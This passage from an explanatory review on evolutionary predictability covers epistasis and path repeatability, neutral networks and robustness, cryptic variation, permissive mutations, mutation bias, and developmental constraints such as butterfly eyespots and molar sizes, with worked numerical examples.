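In *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways*, Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011) studied how the availability of uphill paths changes as the number of mutations grows. They used fitness data on eight individually harmful mutations in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. They counted the direct uphill paths to the fittest genotype, starting from the genotype that differs from it at every site. In one set of four mutations, the normal fungus is the only peak, but just 9 of the 24 direct paths are open. Another set has three peaks and no open path,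 and a third has four peaks and two open paths.

In a house-of-cards landscape, the expected number of open paths is exactly one, however long the sequence is. With L two-letter sites, there are L! direct paths to the fittest genotype. The L genotypes before it on each path have random fitnesses, so the chance that they are in rising order is 1/L!. The actual number of open paths varies a lot, and many of the simulated landscapes had none.

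Adding even a slight slope towards the summit, as in the Rough Mount Fuji model, makes the expected number of open paths grow without limit as sites are added. The fungus data also show more open paths over longer distances. Franke and colleagues conclude that evolution across a whole genome should be able to reach the best genotype, but that the many alternative paths limit how repeatable the route is. This is in some tension with the conclusion from the beta-lactamase, though less than the counts suggest, because Franke and colleagues counted open paths without weighting them by probability. The route could still be fairly repeatable if a few paths are likely and thousands of others are unlikely.

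### Fewer routes, more destinations

Epistasis makes the route to a given peak more predictable by closing paths, but it also creates peaks, which makes it harder to predict which one a population will reach.

Bank (2022), in *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, illustrates both effects with simulations on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes with ten sites, each with two possible letters. She ran 1,000 adaptive walks on each landscape, all from the least fit genotype. Without epistasis, every walk reached the single peak, but the walks took many different routes because the ten mutations could arise in any of 3,628,800 orders. With intermediate epistasis, the routes were more constrained and the walks ended at many different peaks. With maximum epistasis, few routes were open, and the walks stayed near the start and were too short to reach most of the peaks. The final genotypes therefore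 differed most with intermediate epistasis.

We can separate the two effects exactly. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities of ending at each peak, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the probability that two runs that both end at that peak took the same path. Then

path repeatability = q₁²R₁ + q₂²R₂ + …

Closing paths tends to raise the R values. Adding peaks tends to spread the runs over more end points, which lowers end-point repeatability, the sum of the squared q values. For example, if four equally likely paths lead to a single peak, path repeatability is 0.25 and end-point repeatability is 1. If epistasis leaves two equally likely peaks with one path to each, path repeatability rises to 0.5 and end-point repeatability falls to 0.5.

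### Global and idiosyncratic epistasis

Epistasis is global when the fitness of the genetic background is enough to predict a mutation's effect, and idiosyncratic when the effect depends on which particular mutations the background contains. Global epistasis would make evolution simpler to predict, because if every pair of mutations interacted in its own way, prediction would require an enormous table of interactions.

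The most common global pattern is diminishing returns, in which a helpful mutation helps less in fitter backgrounds. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues, 2023) also describes increasing costs, in which a harmful mutation does more harm in fitter backgrounds, and a less common pattern, increasing returns, in which a helpful mutation helps more in fitter backgrounds.

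In 2014, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues reported a yeast experiment that became the standard example of diminishing returns. They let populations founded by 64 closely related genotypes evolve, then sequenced 104 of the evolved clones. A founder's initial fitness strongly predicted how fast its descendants adapted, with less fit founders gaining more fitness. In an earlier talk for KITP (2013), a theoretical physics institute, Kryazhimskiy had reported that the founder's identity had no detectable influence on which mutations its descendants acquired. When the researchers put beneficial mutations into different genetic backgrounds, the mutations consistently had smaller effects in the fitter ones, even when the mutations affected apparently unrelated processes in the cell.

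This makes fitness converge. Suppose fitness has a ceiling of 1.20, and each new mutation closes half of the remaining gap, whichever mutation it is. A population that starts at 1.00 goes to 1.10 and then to 1.15, while one that starts at 1.10 goes to 1.15 and then to 1.175. The difference between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025, even if they share no new mutations. In the yeast experiment, changes in fitness were likewise predictable, while changes in sequence were largely a matter of chance. *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast* cites several microbial studies in which fitter founders adapted more slowly.

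### Where diminishing returns come from

A single interaction between mutations can produce diminishing returns, so they don't necessarily reflect a general rule about how cells work. Diaz-Colunga and colleagues explain this geometrically. For example, mutation 2 might add 0.10 to fitness, while mutation 1 adds 0.05 without mutation 2 but only 0.02 with it. On a graph with the fitness of the background on the horizontal axis and the effect of mutation 1 on the vertical axis, backgrounds with mutation 2 then lie 0.10 further right and 0.03 lower than those without it. A line through the two groups has a slope of −0.03/0.10 = −0.3, which looks like diminishing returns. Other mutations spread the points sideways and make the line flatter, but it still slopes down. If the interaction were positive, the line would slope up.

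A curved relationship between phenotype and fitness has a similar effect. In Fisher's geometric model, which Bank also reviews, fitness falls with distance from an ideal phenotype. Suppose there is a single trait and fitness is minus the square of the distance. A mutation that raises the trait by one unit increases fitness by 5 if the trait starts three units below the ideal (from −9 to −4), but only by 1 if it starts one unit below (from −1 to 0). If two such mutations are available one unit below the ideal, either one alone reaches it, but both together overshoot it by one unit. The fitnesses of ab, Ab, aB and AB are then −1, 0, 0 and −1, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. The genotypes Ab and aB are separate peaks, but both have the ideal phenotype, so two runs can end at different peaks and still agree in fitness and function.

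Even a house-of-cards landscape, where epistasis is as idiosyncratic as possible, shows diminishing returns on average. A mutation's effect is the mutant's fitness minus the background's fitness. If these are independent random numbers with the same variance, the expected effect falls by one unit for each unit of background fitness, which is a slope of −1. Background fitness then explains half of the variance in the effect, because the two fitnesses contribute equally to it. Errors in measuring background fitness also bias the slope downwards.

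Global and idiosyncratic epistasis are therefore not strict alternatives, and a negative slope is weak evidence that fitness determines the effects of mutations. A better test is whether knowing the genotype improves predictions once we know its fitness. The yeast experiment found little sign that genotype helped predict which mutations arose, but a much larger experiment with bacteria found that it helped a great deal in predicting how far resistance rose.

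### Resistance in 258 deletion strains

In *Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance*, Petrungaro, Fink and colleagues (2026) evolved 258 strains of *E. coli*, each missing a different gene, against three antibiotics. For each drug, they ran three replicates of every strain and 36 of a reference strain missing a gene that plays no role in resistance, for a total of 810 populations.

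A robot diluted each culture about every four hours and adjusted the drug dose to keep the culture growing at half the rate at which the reference strain grew without the drug. The dose therefore tracked each population's resistance as it evolved. The experiments lasted 12 to 24 days.

The replicates of the reference strain followed similar courses, especially with nitrofurantoin. The researchers then divided the variance in the final resistance gain among the deletion strains into parts due to genetic background, chance during evolution and measurement error:

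| Antibiotic | Typical gain of the reference strain | Variance due to background | Of which initial resistance | Variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mecillinam | 390-fold | 51.1% | 2.6% | 48.4% |
| Nitrofurantoin | 70-fold | 79.1% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| Trimethoprim | 300-fold | 44.6% | 0.2% | 51.0% |

The strains' initial resistance varied more than tenfold, but it explained about 5% or less of the total variance in these gains. Which gene was missing mattered far more. This suggests that global epistasis did not govern the gains; if it had, initial resistance should have explained most of the variance due to genetic background.

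The percentages describe differences between strains, so background can have a large share even if resistance rises reliably in nearly all of them. They also depend on which strains were chosen. The researchers deliberately included deletions of many genes with known links to resistance, and less relevant deletions would probably have given background a smaller share. Seven strains from patients with urinary-tract infections evolved resistance much as the laboratory strain did, although such strains typically share less than 75% of their genes.

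Initial growth rate explained less than 0.01% of the variance, but this is a weak test of the yeast result because the researchers had tried to exclude strains that grew poorly. The yeast and resistance experiments also measured different outcomes. Growth rate has a ceiling, and populations that approach the same ceiling must converge, whereas resistance to mecillinam and trimethoprim was still rising when the experiments ended. Petrungaro and colleagues note that resistance to tetracycline does level off quickly, and that an earlier study found global epistasis in tetracycline resistance.

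### Function-specific epistasis

Petrungaro and colleagues call it function-specific epistasis when disrupting a particular cell function changes how resistance evolves. For instance, deleting parts of the pumps that expel antibiotics slowed the evolution of resistance to all three drugs. This description is more informative than calling the interactions idiosyncratic, because knowing what a gene does can help predict which deletions will matter.

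The researchers also sequenced 316 populations, favouring strains whose resistance had followed an unusual course. Even in this sample, the most frequently mutated gene was mutated in up to 68% of populations, depending on the drug, and the second most frequently mutated gene in more than half.

A few deletions diverted evolution completely. Nitrofurantoin becomes toxic only after enzymes in the cell activate it, and bacteria usually become resistant through mutations that disable the genes for these enzymes, *nfsA* and *nfsB*. In strains without *lon*, a gene for a protein that breaks down other proteins, mutations in *nfsA* and *nfsB* did not take over, and neither did mutations in the next two most commonly mutated genes. Similarly, in strains without *rodZ*, which helps maintain the cell's shape, mutations in the six genes usually involved in mecillinam resistance did not take over.

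To test whether the usual mutations fail without *lon* or *rodZ*, the researchers deleted seven such genes, one at a time, from reference bacteria that had already evolved resistance. Only the loss of *tolC*, which encodes part of a pump, greatly reduced resistance, and only to nitrofurantoin. The other six deletions, including *lon* and *rodZ*, made little difference. Bacteria with the usual mutations can therefore be highly resistant without *lon*, but populations that start without it don't evolve that resistance, an obstacle that measuring only the final genotype would have missed. Intermediate steps may be unfavourable, but the researchers haven't found the cause.

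Nitrofurantoin also shows that an outcome can be highly repeatable from one starting strain and still depend unusually strongly on which strain that is. Chance had less influence with this drug than with any other tested, and genetic background had more. Petrungaro and colleagues suggest that few mutations provide resistance to it. Replicates would then mostly take the same route, and a strain for which that route is closed would have no easy alternative.

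### Does epistasis within a gene follow any pattern?

In *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape*, Baheti, Raj and Saini (2025) used the DHFR map to study how epistasis changes when single letters change, which is less drastic than deleting a whole gene. Any two of the nine sites leave seven others free to vary, so they could examine each pair of mutations in up to 4^7 = 16,384 backgrounds. They classified the epistasis in each background as positive, negative, absent or one of several kinds of sign epistasis.

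Changing one letter elsewhere in the sequence changed the category of interaction between two mutations in more than half of cases. This is higher-order epistasis, in which the interaction between two mutations depends on a third. Global epistasis was rare. Background fitness explained more than 40% of the variance in a mutation's effect for only 16 of the 108 possible mutations, and 14 of those were at two positions critical to the enzyme's function. However, genotypes of similar fitness had a similar overall mix of helpful and harmful mutations available to them, especially when their fitness was high.

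The editors of the journal eLife called the first version's claims "inadequately supported", and the reviewers raised serious objections, including one about measurement noise. Calculating ε takes four measurements, so if each has an independent error of s, the error in ε is 2s, and the error in the difference in ε between two backgrounds is about 2.8s. The study had counted any ε beyond ±0.05 as epistasis, so a trivial change from 0.04 to 0.06 could move a pair of mutations into another category.

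Another objection is that epistasis can seem to change between backgrounds only because fitness can't fall below 0. If two mutations each break the enzyme and reduce fitness from 1 to 0, the double mutant also has a fitness of 0, so ε is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. In a background where the enzyme is already broken, neither mutation has any effect, so ε is 0.

The revised version, *Fluidity and Predictability of Epistasis on an Intragenic Fitness Landscape*, replaces the fixed threshold with error estimates from six replicates. Much of the variation among nonfunctional genotypes turned out to be noise, but the pattern among functional ones remained. The number of peaks fell from 514 to 127, which suggests that many of the original peaks were not clearly fitter than their neighbours. One reviewer now considers the evidence for dependence on the background strong. Another still finds the statistical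 methods poorly explained, and both doubt that mutations divide neatly into those that follow global epistasis and those that don't.

*High-Order Epistasis in Catalytic Power of Dihydrofolate Reductase* also reports higher-order epistasis in DHFR, based on biochemical measurements of all combinations of six resistance mutations.

### When interactions open paths

Epistasis can open paths to new functions as well as block them. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed a reconstructed ancestor of the proteins that respond to steroid hormones. These proteins switch genes on by binding to short DNA sequences. The ancestor recognised one such sequence, and three later mutations caused one branch of its descendants to recognise a different one.

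The data covered all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at those three sites and one more, tested on both DNA sequences in yeast. The researchers classed each protein as a strong, weak or inactive switch for each sequence, then fitted a model that estimated the contribution of each amino acid, pair and triplet. Single amino acids accounted for more than half of the genetic variance, and triplets for 2%. Pairs accounted for most of the differences in which DNA sequence a protein preferred.

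This result need not contradict the DHFR result, because the two analyses measure different things. Baheti and colleagues counted how often an interaction changes category, which can happen very often even when the changes are small and contribute little to the total variance. The model of Metzger and colleagues also accounts for upper and lower limits on activity, whose effects can otherwise be mistaken for interactions.

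Metzger and colleagues found that pairwise interactions increase the number of working proteins and greatly increase the number of single mutations that switch a protein from binding one DNA sequence to binding the other. If each amino acid contributed independently, an amino acid that favoured the first sequence would favour it in every protein, and a switch would often require several replacements. With pairwise interactions, replacing one amino acid also changes its interactions with the other three, which can reverse the protein's preference.

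The same interactions that block some orders of mutations can therefore make a new function easier to evolve. They also give separate populations more ways to evolve it, so these populations may well evolve the same function with different sequences.

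## What does drift along neutral networks do to later outcomes?

An adaptive walk ends at a peak because every step has to raise fitness. But mutations that do not affect fitness can also spread through a population by chance, which is called genetic drift. If such mutations connect many genotypes into a neutral network, a population can keep changing genotype without gaining fitness. It may then come within one mutation of fitter genotypes that it could not reach at the start, and which of them it finds may differ from run to run.

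### Words, proteins and RNA shapes

The biologist John Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a game of turning one word into another by changing one letter at a time, where every intermediate must also be a word. Gong, Suchard and Bloom (2013) give his example in *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein*: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. The order matters, because changing W to G first would produce GORD, which is not a word. If all words count as equally good, the game is a walk on a neutral network. Maynard Smith argued that proteins can evolve this way only if the working ones form connected networks.

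RNA provided early evidence that such networks exist. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of letters that folds back on itself as G pairs with C, A with U and sometimes G with U. The pattern of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, or shape, and a computer can predict it from the sequence. In *From sequences to shapes and back* (1994), Schuster, Fontana, Stadler and Hofacker studied this relation between sequence and shape as a genotype–phenotype map. They found far more sequences than shapes, and some shapes had many more sequences than others. Sequences with the same shape were scattered across the whole space of sequences, and those with common shapes formed networks that crossed it. Any sequence could be changed into one with any given common shape by far fewer mutations than the chain has letters.

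The pairing rules help explain why these networks are so large. A G–C pair can become G–U and then A–U through single changes, and the letters stay paired throughout. But turning G–C into C–G takes two changes, and the pair is broken in between. A single shape can therefore have several networks that single neutral mutations do not connect. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen examined a shape with 18 letters and six pairs. The sequences that could form these pairs fell into 2^6 = 64 separate sets. In the one set they searched completely, they found two networks of sequences that folded into the right shape, one with 51,028 sequences and one with 5,169.

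### How a population leaves a network

Suppose mutations are rare, so that nearly all individuals have the same genotype. When a neutral mutation arises, it usually dies out by chance, but occasionally it spreads to everyone. The population then has a new genotype, with a partly different set of neighbours. After many such replacements, most of the mutants it can produce may be ones it could not produce at the start. The population leaves the network when one of these mutants is fitter and takes over.

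A simple example is a neutral network of five genotypes in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with each a single mutation from the next. A population starts at genotype 3 and is equally likely to drift in either direction. Two fitter genotypes, P and Q, are next to the ends of the row, and the population leaves the network as soon as it reaches an end next to one of them.

| Fitter genotypes | Repeatability of the final sequence | Repeatability of the final function |
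|---|---|---|
| P next to genotype 1, none at the other end | 1 | 1 |
| P next to 1 and Q next to 5, same function | 0.5 | 1 |
| P next to 1 and Q next to 5, different functions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without neutral mutations, the population would stay at genotype 3 in all three cases. Drift lets it escape, and in the first two rows every population ends with the same new function. But when there are two exits, drift also makes the final sequence random, and in the last row it makes the function random too.

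The outcome also depends on where the population starts. A population that starts at genotype 2 reaches P three times out of four, so the sequence's repeatability rises to 0.625. Two populations can therefore have the same phenotype and fitness but different chances of reaching P.

### Populations gather where mutations do least harm

A population drifting on a neutral network can become concentrated on sequences with many neutral neighbours. Van Nimwegen and colleagues assumed that all genotypes on the network are equally fit and those around it are much less fit. A sequence of 18 letters has 54 neighbours. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, a sequence with 24 neutral neighbours passes on the right shape to 72% of its offspring, while one with five passes it on to 55%. The first sequence's descendants will become more common, although both sequences are equally fit.

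In a very large population, the shares settle where, for every genotype,

share × average number of neutral neighbours = sum of its neutral neighbours' shares.

The population's average number of neutral neighbours depends only on how the network is connected. The shares of the population at each genotype form the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, and the average is the corresponding eigenvalue. For the row of five genotypes without exits, the shares are 13.4%, 23.2%, 26.8%, 23.2% and 13.4%, and the average is 1.73. It would be 1.6 if the population were spread evenly.

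In this example, genotypes 2, 3 and 4 all have two neutral neighbours, but genotype 3 has the largest share because its neighbours are themselves better connected. It is therefore too simple to say that populations move towards well-connected genotypes. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) criticises this claim and reports that the degree of concentration depends on the topology of the whole network. There is no concentration if a mutation replaces a genotype with a random one, because a parent's position on the network then does not affect its mutant offspring.

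In the RNA network of 51,028 sequences, the average sequence has 12.0 neutral neighbours. The theory predicts an average of 15.7 in a large population, which is 31% more. Simulated populations of 10,000 molecules reached this value whether they started from a sequence with 24 neutral neighbours or one with five, so robustness to mutation was highly repeatable.

Concentration makes the exact sequence only slightly more repeatable. In the row of five genotypes, it raises the chance that individuals from two separate populations have the same genotype from 0.20 to 0.215.

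The effect also requires a large supply of mutations. In simulations by van Nimwegen and colleagues, populations had about 12 neutral neighbours on average when population size times mutation rate was well below 1, as if they had visited every sequence equally often. The average reached 15.7 only when the product was about 500.

### Hidden variation in a fluorescent protein

Genotypes that are equivalent in one environment may differ in another. Biologists call such differences cryptic, or hidden, variation. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues tested how this variation affects adaptation, using a yellow fluorescent protein in *E. coli*. As Lee and Marx describe in *Tales from the crypt(ic)*, the researchers first mutated the protein's gene at random. They then put four populations through four rounds of selection, each time keeping the 20% of cells in each population whose yellow fluorescence was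 closest to the original. Mutations could build up as long as they left the colour roughly unchanged.

The researchers then selected for green fluorescence, which the original protein emits only weakly. They kept the greenest 0.1% of variants in each of four rounds. Control populations went through the same selection but started without any hidden variation.

The populations with hidden variation adapted faster and reached higher fitness. Most of their advantage appeared in the first round. Both groups then improved at similar rates, and the gap remained. In a related experiment with an RNA enzyme, the advantage kept growing for five rounds, so its size and timing appear to depend on the system.

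The populations with hidden variation ended with a wider variety of genotypes than the controls, whose genotypes were very similar. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the intermediates between the original gene and the final ones. In the controls, almost every mutation would have helped in any order. In the populations with hidden variation, nearly every route included a step that would have been harmful during selection for green.

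For example, suppose mutations A and B each reduce green fluorescence, but A, B and C together produce the brightest green. Selection for green removes A and B whenever they arise, so a population can't build the combination one mutation at a time. If A and B don't affect yellow fluorescence, both can accumulate as hidden variation before selection for green begins, and C then completes the combination. A second population may have accumulated D and E instead and will climb a different peak. All the populations became greener, but those with more routes to green were less likely to take the same one.

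Lee and Marx expect hidden variation to matter most on rugged landscapes. Sign epistasis is common within single proteins, but beneficial mutations in different genes more often change only the size of each other's benefits. Hidden variation may therefore have a weaker effect on whole cells.

Natural differences between species can also affect later outcomes. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) evolved four versions of an enzyme, all descended from a common ancestor, toward the same new function. The outcomes differed, and initial fitness predicted them poorly, with one version that started low ending well above the others. Some of the original differences between the versions may have come from natural selection rather than drift.

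### Does robustness speed up adaptation?

A robust protein has more neutral neighbours, so fewer of its mutations can produce anything new. But it can accumulate more mutations without losing its function, so it can reach more of the network. Lee and Marx cite a theoretical result that robustness speeds up adaptation if useful mutations are available from only a few places on the network, because the population has to drift to reach those places. If useful mutations are available almost everywhere, drift helps little and robustness slows adaptation.

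Robustness helped in further work with the yellow fluorescent protein, reported in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026). Strong selection on the original colour produced proteins that folded better and tolerated more mutations, and these proteins then evolved the new colour faster. According to Li and colleagues, proteins evolving in large populations also tend to become more stable and robust, in line with the theory of van Nimwegen and colleagues.

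### Permissive mutations

A permissive mutation does little or nothing on its own but makes another mutation tolerable. Gong and colleagues studied a series of 39 mutations that spread as an influenza protein evolved. They built every intermediate and also put each mutation alone into the original protein. Several were harmful there, although they had spread harmlessly in nature. These mutations made the protein less stable, and stabilising mutations had arrived before or with them.

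Suppose a protein works as long as its stability is above 0, and its stability starts at 1. A mutation that lowers stability by 2 breaks the protein. If another mutation first raises stability to 3, the same mutation lowers it only to 1, and the protein works throughout. Any first mutation that adds more than 1 would be enough, so many different histories could permit the same change.

The receptor for the stress hormone cortisol seems to have been less flexible. It became specific to cortisol more than 400 million years ago. Harms and Thornton rebuilt its ancestor and introduced the changes that had switched its hormone preference, but the resulting receptor did not function. When they also added two other historical changes, the receptor worked and was specific to cortisol. Those two changes had no detectable effect on the ancestor by themselves, so selection for cortisol specificity could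 not have favoured them before the switch.

Harms and Thornton then screened other mutations to see which could have made the same switch possible. According to Lee and Marx, they found only one, which had actually occurred. Thornton concluded that if evolution started again from ancestral conditions, "we would almost certainly end up with a radically different biology" (UChicago Medicine, *Evolution depends on rare chance events, "molecular time travel" experiments show*).

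The screen alone does not justify such a broad conclusion. Lee and Marx point out that it tested only for mutations compatible with one known set of later changes. A different set might also have produced a cortisol-specific receptor and might have needed different permissive mutations, or none.

Starr, Picton and Thornton looked for such alternatives in *Alternative evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein* (2017). They applied deep mutational scanning, which measures huge numbers of variants together, to a related protein, the reconstructed ancestor whose DNA-binding preference Metzger and colleagues later analysed. They found hundreds of sequences that performed the new function at least as well as the one that evolved, through a variety of biochemical mechanisms. All of them needed earlier permissive changes, but not always the ones that occurred historically.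 Starting from a different point on the ancestral function's network would probably have led to a different sequence and mechanism.

This supports Thornton's view about sequences and mechanisms, but it gives less reason to expect different functions, because all these alternatives bind the new DNA sequence. Li and colleagues also caution that a receptor that works in a yeast assay might have failed in the animal or been unreachable through evolution.

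### How long do predictions stay valid?

Permissive mutations are striking examples of epistasis. As a protein evolves, epistasis also gradually changes the effects of its other possible mutations. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, measured how fast this happens in the DNA-binding part of steroid receptors. They reconstructed seven ancestral versions and added two modern ones, covering 700 million years of evolution. In each version, they made all 19 possible amino acid replacements at each of 76 sites and measured in yeast how strongly the mutants switched on a gene for a fluorescent protein.

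The effects of 60% of the mutations differed significantly between the nine proteins, and 22% of mutations raised activity in some proteins and lowered it in others. Each historical change altered the effects of about 60 other mutations on average, mostly by small amounts. For 92% of the mutations whose effects changed, a random walk with a constant rate and no preferred direction best described the change.

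Park and colleagues summarised the rate as a half-life. They compared a mutation's effects in two proteins using r², which is 1 if the effects in one protein predict those in the other perfectly and 0 if they predict nothing. The half-life is the amount of sequence divergence at which r² has fallen to one half:

r² = (1/2)^(divergence / half-life).

With a half-life of 20%, r² is 0.25 once 40% of the sequence has changed. The ancestor of all steroid receptors and the modern human cortisol receptor differ by 42% in this region, and predictions from one to the other varied greatly in quality:

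| Half-life of the mutation's effect | Share of mutations | r² between ancestor and human receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% divergence | About 25% | 0.10 |
| 50% to 200% | 20% | 0.68 |
| Over 200% | 54% | 0.98 |

Half-lives above 100% are extrapolations from very slow decay. The last row is also less encouraging than it looks, because most of the mutations whose effects never changed destroyed the protein in every version, so effects stay predictable mainly for mutations that don't work.

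Changes in the effects of mutations opened some evolutionary paths and closed others. Among mutations with short half-lives, 90% of those the ancestor could tolerate became intolerable in at least one descendant, and 55% of those it could not tolerate later became tolerable. Looking only at the mutations that spread therefore misses many that could have spread if other changes had come first.

The rate of decay is more predictable than its direction. Estimates of a mutation's rate from five of the nine proteins agreed fairly well with estimates from all nine (r² = 0.8). But even complete knowledge of the interactions would not be enough to predict a mutation's later effect, because that depends on which other mutations happen to spread first.

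Researchers disagree about how much of this change neutral drift alone can produce. In *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied entrenchment, in which later changes make an earlier one harmful to reverse. Previous simulations that found strong entrenchment without adaptation scored sequences with a statistical model fitted to thousands of related proteins, many with different functions. The new study found that sequences in such simulations could score outside the range seen for one protein across vertebrate species after as few as three changes.

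When Schmelkin and colleagues rejected every change that took the score outside this range, most of the entrenchment disappeared. In one protein, about 52 sites changed on average, but only 3.4% of reversals took the score outside the range. They conclude that strong entrenchment in nature probably comes from non-neutral evolution, which may include adaptation.

This weakens the case that drift alone makes proteins unpredictable, but it does not overturn the measurements from the steroid receptors. Schmelkin and colleagues simulated reversals of changes that had occurred, while Park and colleagues measured all possible replacements. The simulations also use a model of interactions between pairs of sites, and interactions among more sites might produce more entrenchment. On the other hand, the receptor family did not evolve purely neutrally, since its genes duplicated and gained new functions.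 Even so, the effects of replacements did not change systematically faster after duplications.

Both results are compatible with interactions between mutations changing slowly. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1*, a 2026 study, found that these interactions in the enzyme could be partly predicted from its distant relatives. This contradicts the idea that interactions change completely as soon as the sequence does, as they can in a highly rugged NK landscape.

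### Exits, time and population size

In the row of five genotypes, a single exit guarantees the same outcome only if the population has unlimited time to find it. If selection changes or the experiment ends first, some runs will have left the network and others will not. If each run has a 5% chance of having found the exit by then, repeatability is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, because nearly all runs are still on the network. It falls to 0.5 when the chance is 50% and returns to 0.905 when the chance is 95%. Neutral drift can therefore lower repeatability for a while before raising it again. If the necessary permissive mutation is very rare, as the cortisol receptor's may have been, the runs may never reach that later stage.

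When a neutral network has many exits, the outcome depends more on how they are distributed across it. If the same new function is available from most parts of the network, populations can drift far apart and still evolve it, though probably with different sequences. If each region borders a different function, drift before the environment changes can determine which function evolves.

A larger population can make the result more predictable. If it occupies all five genotypes in the row, both P and Q arise by mutation in every run. If P is fitter, it should win nearly every time. A small population occupies one genotype at a time and evolves to whichever of P and Q arises first.

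Real networks are usually too large for any population to occupy completely. A protein of 240 amino acids, about the size of the fluorescent protein, has roughly ten million possible pairs of amino acid changes and far more combinations of three or four. Each population with hidden variation could contain only a small sample of these combinations, so even large populations started the selection for green fluorescence with different variants.

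## How do development and mutation narrow the outcomes on offer?

Most of the calculations so far assume that all of a genotype's neighbours are equally likely to arise, but real mutations occur at very different rates. Development, the process that builds a body from its genes, also makes mutations more likely to produce some phenotypes than others. Selection can act only on variants that have arisen, so fitness alone may not predict where a population ends up.

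### Constraint, bias and selection

A form may be missing from nature because no available mutation produces it (a developmental constraint), because mutations produce it only rarely (a developmental bias), or because mutations produce it regularly but selection removes it.

Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by surveying living species, because the same form would be missing under each. They can instead study new mutants before selection has had much effect on them, or breed for the missing form. If many generations of breeding produce no change toward the form, natural selection against it is not the only obstacle.

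### Why arrival rates matter

In the two-mutation example, A and B arose equally often, so the chance that each took over first depended only on its fitness gain. Suppose instead that they arise at rates μ_A and μ_B, with gains s_A and s_B. If mutations are rare and the gains are small,

chance that A takes over first = μ_A s_A / (μ_A s_A + μ_B s_B).

In the following cases, B's gain is always three times as large as A's:

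| How much more often A arises | Chance that A takes over first | Repeatability of the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 times | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 times | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 27 times | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Selection favours B equally strongly in every row, yet A usually wins in the last two. A moderate mutation bias towards A, the less beneficial mutation, makes evolution less repeatable because it brings A's and B's chances of winning closer together, while a strong bias makes evolution more repeatable.

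If A and B lie on separate peaks, the bias also affects which peak the population reaches. The bias matters less in a large population, where both mutations are often present at once, but a population of any size can't evolve B if no mutation produces it.

Experiments with *E. coli* show that the types of mutation that arise most often affect the supply of beneficial ones. As Li and colleagues describe, Deepa Agashe and colleagues altered the bacterium's DNA-copying machinery to create strains that favoured different types of mutation. Strains that favoured types rare in normal *E. coli* had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. In strains that exaggerated the normal bias, beneficial mutations made up a much smaller share of new mutations, in some cases about a tenth as large.

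A likely reason is that normal *E. coli* has had many chances to acquire the beneficial mutations it produces often, so more of the remaining ones are types it produces rarely. This is evidence that mutation bias changes which improvements are available. It doesn't show how often populations with different biases would end at different peaks.

Bias can also arise in how a protein's sequence determines its function. Herrera-Álvarez, Thornton and colleagues studied variants of reconstructed ancestral steroid receptors, from the same protein family that Metzger and colleagues analysed, and mapped which DNA sequences the variants recognise. Some DNA preferences were more common among the variants than others, partly because many more protein sequences produce them. This bias favoured the preferences that later evolved. This suggests that the bias helped steer the receptors' evolution, but the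 evidence comes from one protein family with one history, and selection may have favoured the same preferences.

### Butterfly eyespots

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has two eyespots on each forewing, a small one in front and a larger one behind. Their sizes are genetically correlated, so butterflies with genes for one large spot tend to have genes for two. In 2002, Beldade, Koops and Brakefield tested whether this correlation prevents the spots from evolving in opposite directions. They bred butterflies for every combination of larger and smaller spots, and all the combinations evolved, including a larger front spot with a smaller rear one.

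In 2008, Allen, Beldade, Zwaan and Brakefield compared spot size with spot colour, meaning the proportions of black and gold in each spot. Selection readily made both spots blacker or both more golden, but it could not make one blacker and the other more golden. At the start, the two spots were about as strongly correlated in colour as in size, so the strength of the correlation did not predict which combinations selection could produce.

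The way eyespots develop may explain this. Cells at the centre of each future spot send a signal, and the cells around them produce pigment according to its strength. A spot's size depends on the signal from its own centre, so a mutation can affect one spot more than the other. Colour depends on how the wing tissue responds to the signal, and both spots share that response.

The breeders chose the parents and still failed with colour, so natural selection can't be the only obstacle. The combination may still be possible, because a rare mutation might separate the two colours, and an experiment of this length could easily miss it.

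### A rule for the sizes of molars

The lower molars of mammals develop one after another, from front to back. *Testing the inhibitory cascade model in Mesozoic and Cenozoic mammaliaforms* (Halliday and Goswami, 2013) describes experiments on developing mouse teeth in which molars further back grew faster if researchers cut them free from the teeth in front at an early stage. These experiments led to the inhibitory cascade model, in which the surrounding tissue stimulates each molar's growth while the molars already forming in front inhibit it.

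The balance between the two determines whether the molars get larger or smaller towards the back. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the areas of the three molars, the model predicts

m₃/m₁ = 2 × (m₂/m₁) − 1.

Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging gives m₂ = (m₁ + m₃)/2, so the second molar is the average of its neighbours and, as Evans (2016) also shows, makes up one third of the total area. Areas of 10, 8 and 6 fit the rule, as do 6, 8 and 10, but 8, 10 and 6 do not. Under the rule, the three teeth can vary in only two independent ways instead of three, through the size of the first molar and the change from each tooth to the next.

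Selection can still favor particular combinations among those that fit the mouse rule. Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall report in *Evolution of murine dentitions along the path of least developmental resistance* that the rule predicted the range of tooth patterns in related rodents with different diets.

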